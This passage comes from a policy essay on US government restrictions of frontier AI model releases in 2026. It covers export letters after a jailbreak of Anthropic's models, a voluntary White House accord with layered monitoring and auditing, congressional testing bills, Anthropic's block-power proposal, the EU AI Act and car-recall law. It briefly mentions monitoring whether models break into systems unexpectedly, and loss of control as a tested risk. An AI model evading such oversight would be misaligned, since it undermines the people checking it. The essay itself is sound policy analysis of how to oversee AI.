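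OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others. The company called the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

The June 12 letter had just shown what could happen to a company that refused such a request. Suppose a developer thinks the government's concern is baseless and that a month's delay would cost it $50 million. If refusing has no consequences, the developer releases the model. If refusing carries a one-in-five chance of a shutdown that would cost $500 million, the expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so the developer accepts the delay. Officials can get this delay without sending or even mentioning a letter, and without showing that their concern was justified.

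OpenAI may have agreed for other reasons. It also gave a safety reason for releasing the models in phases, saying benchmarks could not capture every way people might use them. It may have wanted a good relationship with the officials still designing the framework. But the threat became more explicit in July, when the head of BIS told Congress the agency had "tools" for developers who avoided testing.

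The threat may also have changed how companies prepare for another order. While the controls were in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy so that it could collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If it can identify foreign users next time, it could obey a similar letter without cutting off Americans. But that would also make such a letter less disruptive at home, so the government might be more tempted to send one.

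### A finished framework that nobody can read

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

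By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can help find weaknesses in a model only if the developer is free to give it access.

The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train models to do well on it. That reason does not apply to the review procedure, because officials could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can object, all without revealing any test questions.

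In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. This claim goes further than the best-documented cases, the order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. But companies have little reason to publicise private requests, and the claim is hard to prove or disprove because the framework is unpublished.

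### What the September accord adds

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into computer systems unexpectedly. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

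On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date.

The accord gives outsiders something to measure a developer's conduct against, which they lacked in June. If a company ignores its own auditor's warning about a jailbreak, that is better evidence of carelessness than an official's impression of its attitude. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method, so one company could choose a stricter auditor than another.

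The published descriptions also mention no limit on Commerce's use of export letters. A company could pass every audit and still receive one.

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make government testing compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would check whether the models have serious hacking abilities or can help users with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

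The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In most respects, this would be a licensing system with a time limit.

The bill would have given officials more time to test Fable 5 before its public release. It is less clear that the bill would have helped on 12 June, because a jailbreak found after release is not a modification by the developer. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might also not trust recommendations from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

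OpenAI's proposal is milder. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An evaluation can still be useful even if CAISI cannot block a release, because a developer that ignored a published warning would have trouble justifying its decision after an attack.

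The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over hosted models. As reported, neither House bill would limit is-informed letters or require Commerce to give its reasons in them. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, although members can reintroduce them.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models two days before it used such a power against his company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject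 to protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish their test results and hire an independent evaluator, which would publish its own assessment.

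For the power to block models, Anthropic offers a set of options from which lawmakers could choose. Under one version, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- the developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that a model, even with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

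The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. The rule could require the agency to ask a court for any of these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a temporary measure could take effect before a court ruled, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic obviously benefits from a rule that makes the company hard to shut down. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would also accuse it of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds weaken that accusation because they exempt the small companies that would struggle most with the cost. But a competitor that grows past the thresholds would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

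The proposal has a larger weakness in an emergency, because it bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the NSA discovered a serious danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency would have to wait for the evaluator to agree before acting. Gottheimer makes the related objection that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

### The European Commission's powers

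The European Union already has a law of this kind. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure Anthropic uses.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A careless response to a dangerous jailbreak could therefore by itself break the law. The Commerce Department had no such rule to apply to Anthropic.

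The European Commission can ask a developer for documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

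The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an emergency. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. The same rules apply to French and American developers, which makes it harder to single out a company for its nationality.

The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June, because it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. The powers also cover only the European market, so they would not stop a customer in Ohio from using the model. The Act is vague about how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can ask for its withdrawal, requiring only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A hostile Commission could abuse this standard, though it would have to defend its decision in court.

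### How car recalls work

American law on car recalls treats the danger of a product separately from the conduct of its maker. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect for free. If the manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but before ordering one it must publish an initial decision and let the manufacturer respond.

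A recall addresses the defect, and a separate fine punishes a manufacturer that hides it. In 2014, for example, General Motors paid $35 million for reporting faulty ignition switches too late, but the cars would have needed the same repair if it had reported them on time.

A recall can also leave the product in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update, and owners kept driving them. An AI developer could similarly tighten a hosted model's filters for every customer without admitting that officials were right about the danger.

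But that recall came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation, and court cases can take even longer. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose rear brakes it thought were prone to locking. It lost four years later because it could not prove the defect. Requiring that proof guards against mistaken officials, but an AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended.

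An AI recall law would therefore need a much faster procedure. It would also need to define a defect. People can jailbreak every current model, so a law that counted every jailbreak as a defect would let officials recall any model they liked. A sensible definition would cover only jailbreaks that give attackers substantial help they could not easily get elsewhere.

### The case against any licensing power

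Some critics think the government should not have the power to license models. They point out that regulators often know less about a technology than its developers do, and Amodei accepts that this can make regulation both ineffective and burdensome. Officials can also use their power over product approvals to reward friends and punish critics. And a licence requirement slows down defenders while attackers use downloadable foreign models.

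The government would still have other tools. The June 2 order directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the Treasury to organise a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Both measures can work whichever model an attacker uses.

The weakness of this view is that prosecution comes after the attack, and police cannot arrest a hacker whom a foreign government protects. Better defences help against all attackers, but small hospitals and water companies may take years to install them. If a model could substantially help thousands of people attack such places, a government that could only wait and prosecute would be failing in a basic duty.

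Refusing to create a licensing power also does not prevent licensing. The United States had no licensing law for AI models in June, and the President had just disclaimed one, but Commerce required a licence anyway. People who oppose licensing should therefore want Congress to narrow the use of is-informed letters against hosted models.

A recall power is a middle position between licensing and doing nothing. It lets developers release models without waiting for the permission that licensing requires of all of them, and the government has to justify stopping one. This answers much of the objection to licensing while still letting officials act against a particular danger.

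### The rules side by side

The table compares the June 12 letter with the AI Act, the law on car recalls, and the version of Anthropic's proposal that uses court enforcement.

| | June 12 letter | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act | US car recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use or diversion, plus a power over emerging technology | One of four listed violations | "Necessary and appropriate" | A safety defect or a breach of a federal safety standard |
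| Evidence required | The letter gave no supporting facts | Published reports and an independent evaluation | Documents and, where needed, an evaluation of the model | Test results, complaints and failure reports |
| Notice | None required | A lawsuit first, except in an imminent catastrophe | Usually at least ten working days, except in an emergency | A published initial decision and a chance to respond |
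| Scope | Two models, for all foreign persons worldwide | Usually future models, and models already in use only in extreme cases | The model on the EU market | Every vehicle with the defect |
| Time limit | None | Until the developer corrects the violation, with temporary measures ending sooner unless a court upholds them | None fixed | None fixed, but the manufacturer can end the problem by repairing the vehicles |
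| Review | Very limited | Fast review by a court | EU courts | Federal courts |
| Equal application | One company | The same standard for equally capable models | All developers of models with systemic risk | All manufacturers |

The letter is weakest on evidence and equal application. Its advantage was speed, but a government can act quickly and still have to explain itself afterwards. The European rules let officials skip the usual notice in an emergency, and Anthropic's proposal allows temporary measures.

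### June 2026 under Anthropic's proposal

Suppose Congress had enacted this version of Anthropic's proposal well before June, with temporary measures that expired after seven days unless a court upheld them. The seven-day limit is an assumption, because Anthropic suggests only "a set period". The third column follows from the proposal's terms, and the fourth is conjecture.

| Date | What actually happened | What the proposal would require or allow | Conjecture |
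|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anthropic could release them without permission but would have to publish its test results | The evaluator was already testing Fable 5's safeguards |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak | Nobody would have to report it, because a jailbreak alone does not count as a "Critical Safety Incident" | Amazon would have told the agency anyway |
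| 12 June | Commerce imposed the controls and Anthropic shut down both models | The agency could not act without one of the four violations | The agency would have asked the evaluator for an urgent check, and Fable 5 would have stayed online |
| 13–15 June | Anthropic's staff went to Washington for talks | If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could sue, and could restrict the model temporarily if the danger was imminent | The evaluator would have found that weaker models gave the same results, and the agency would have dropped the matter |
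| 19 June | Talks continued | A temporary restriction imposed on 12 June would end unless a court had upheld it | There would have been no restriction to end |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected institutions use Mythos 5 again | Mythos 5 would need no exemption unless it was under a restriction of its own | Glasswing partners would have used it throughout |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic announced its new classifier | Anthropic would have no deadline for a new classifier | The classifier would have arrived later, or not at all |

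On these assumptions, defenders would have kept both models, but the fix would probably have been slower. That seems a good trade if Amazon's finding was as minor as the public evidence suggests.

The result would be much worse if the NSA had secret evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers most of Mythos's abilities. An evaluator without access to that evidence might have found nothing wrong, leaving the agency no legal way to act. The agency could more easily handle the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, because it could demand Anthropic's records of how the company controlled its partners' access.

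Two changes would fix most of this. First, developers should have to report, within a day or two, any jailbreak that gives attackers substantial new help. The 15 days Anthropic proposes for other serious incidents would be far too long. Second, government testers such as CAISI or the NSA should be able to restrict a model for a few days if they put their reasons in writing and show a judge any evidence they cannot share with the developer. The restriction should apply equally to Americans and foreigners and at first cover only the dangerous function, so that a hospital in Canada could keep using Fable 5 for everything else during the tests.
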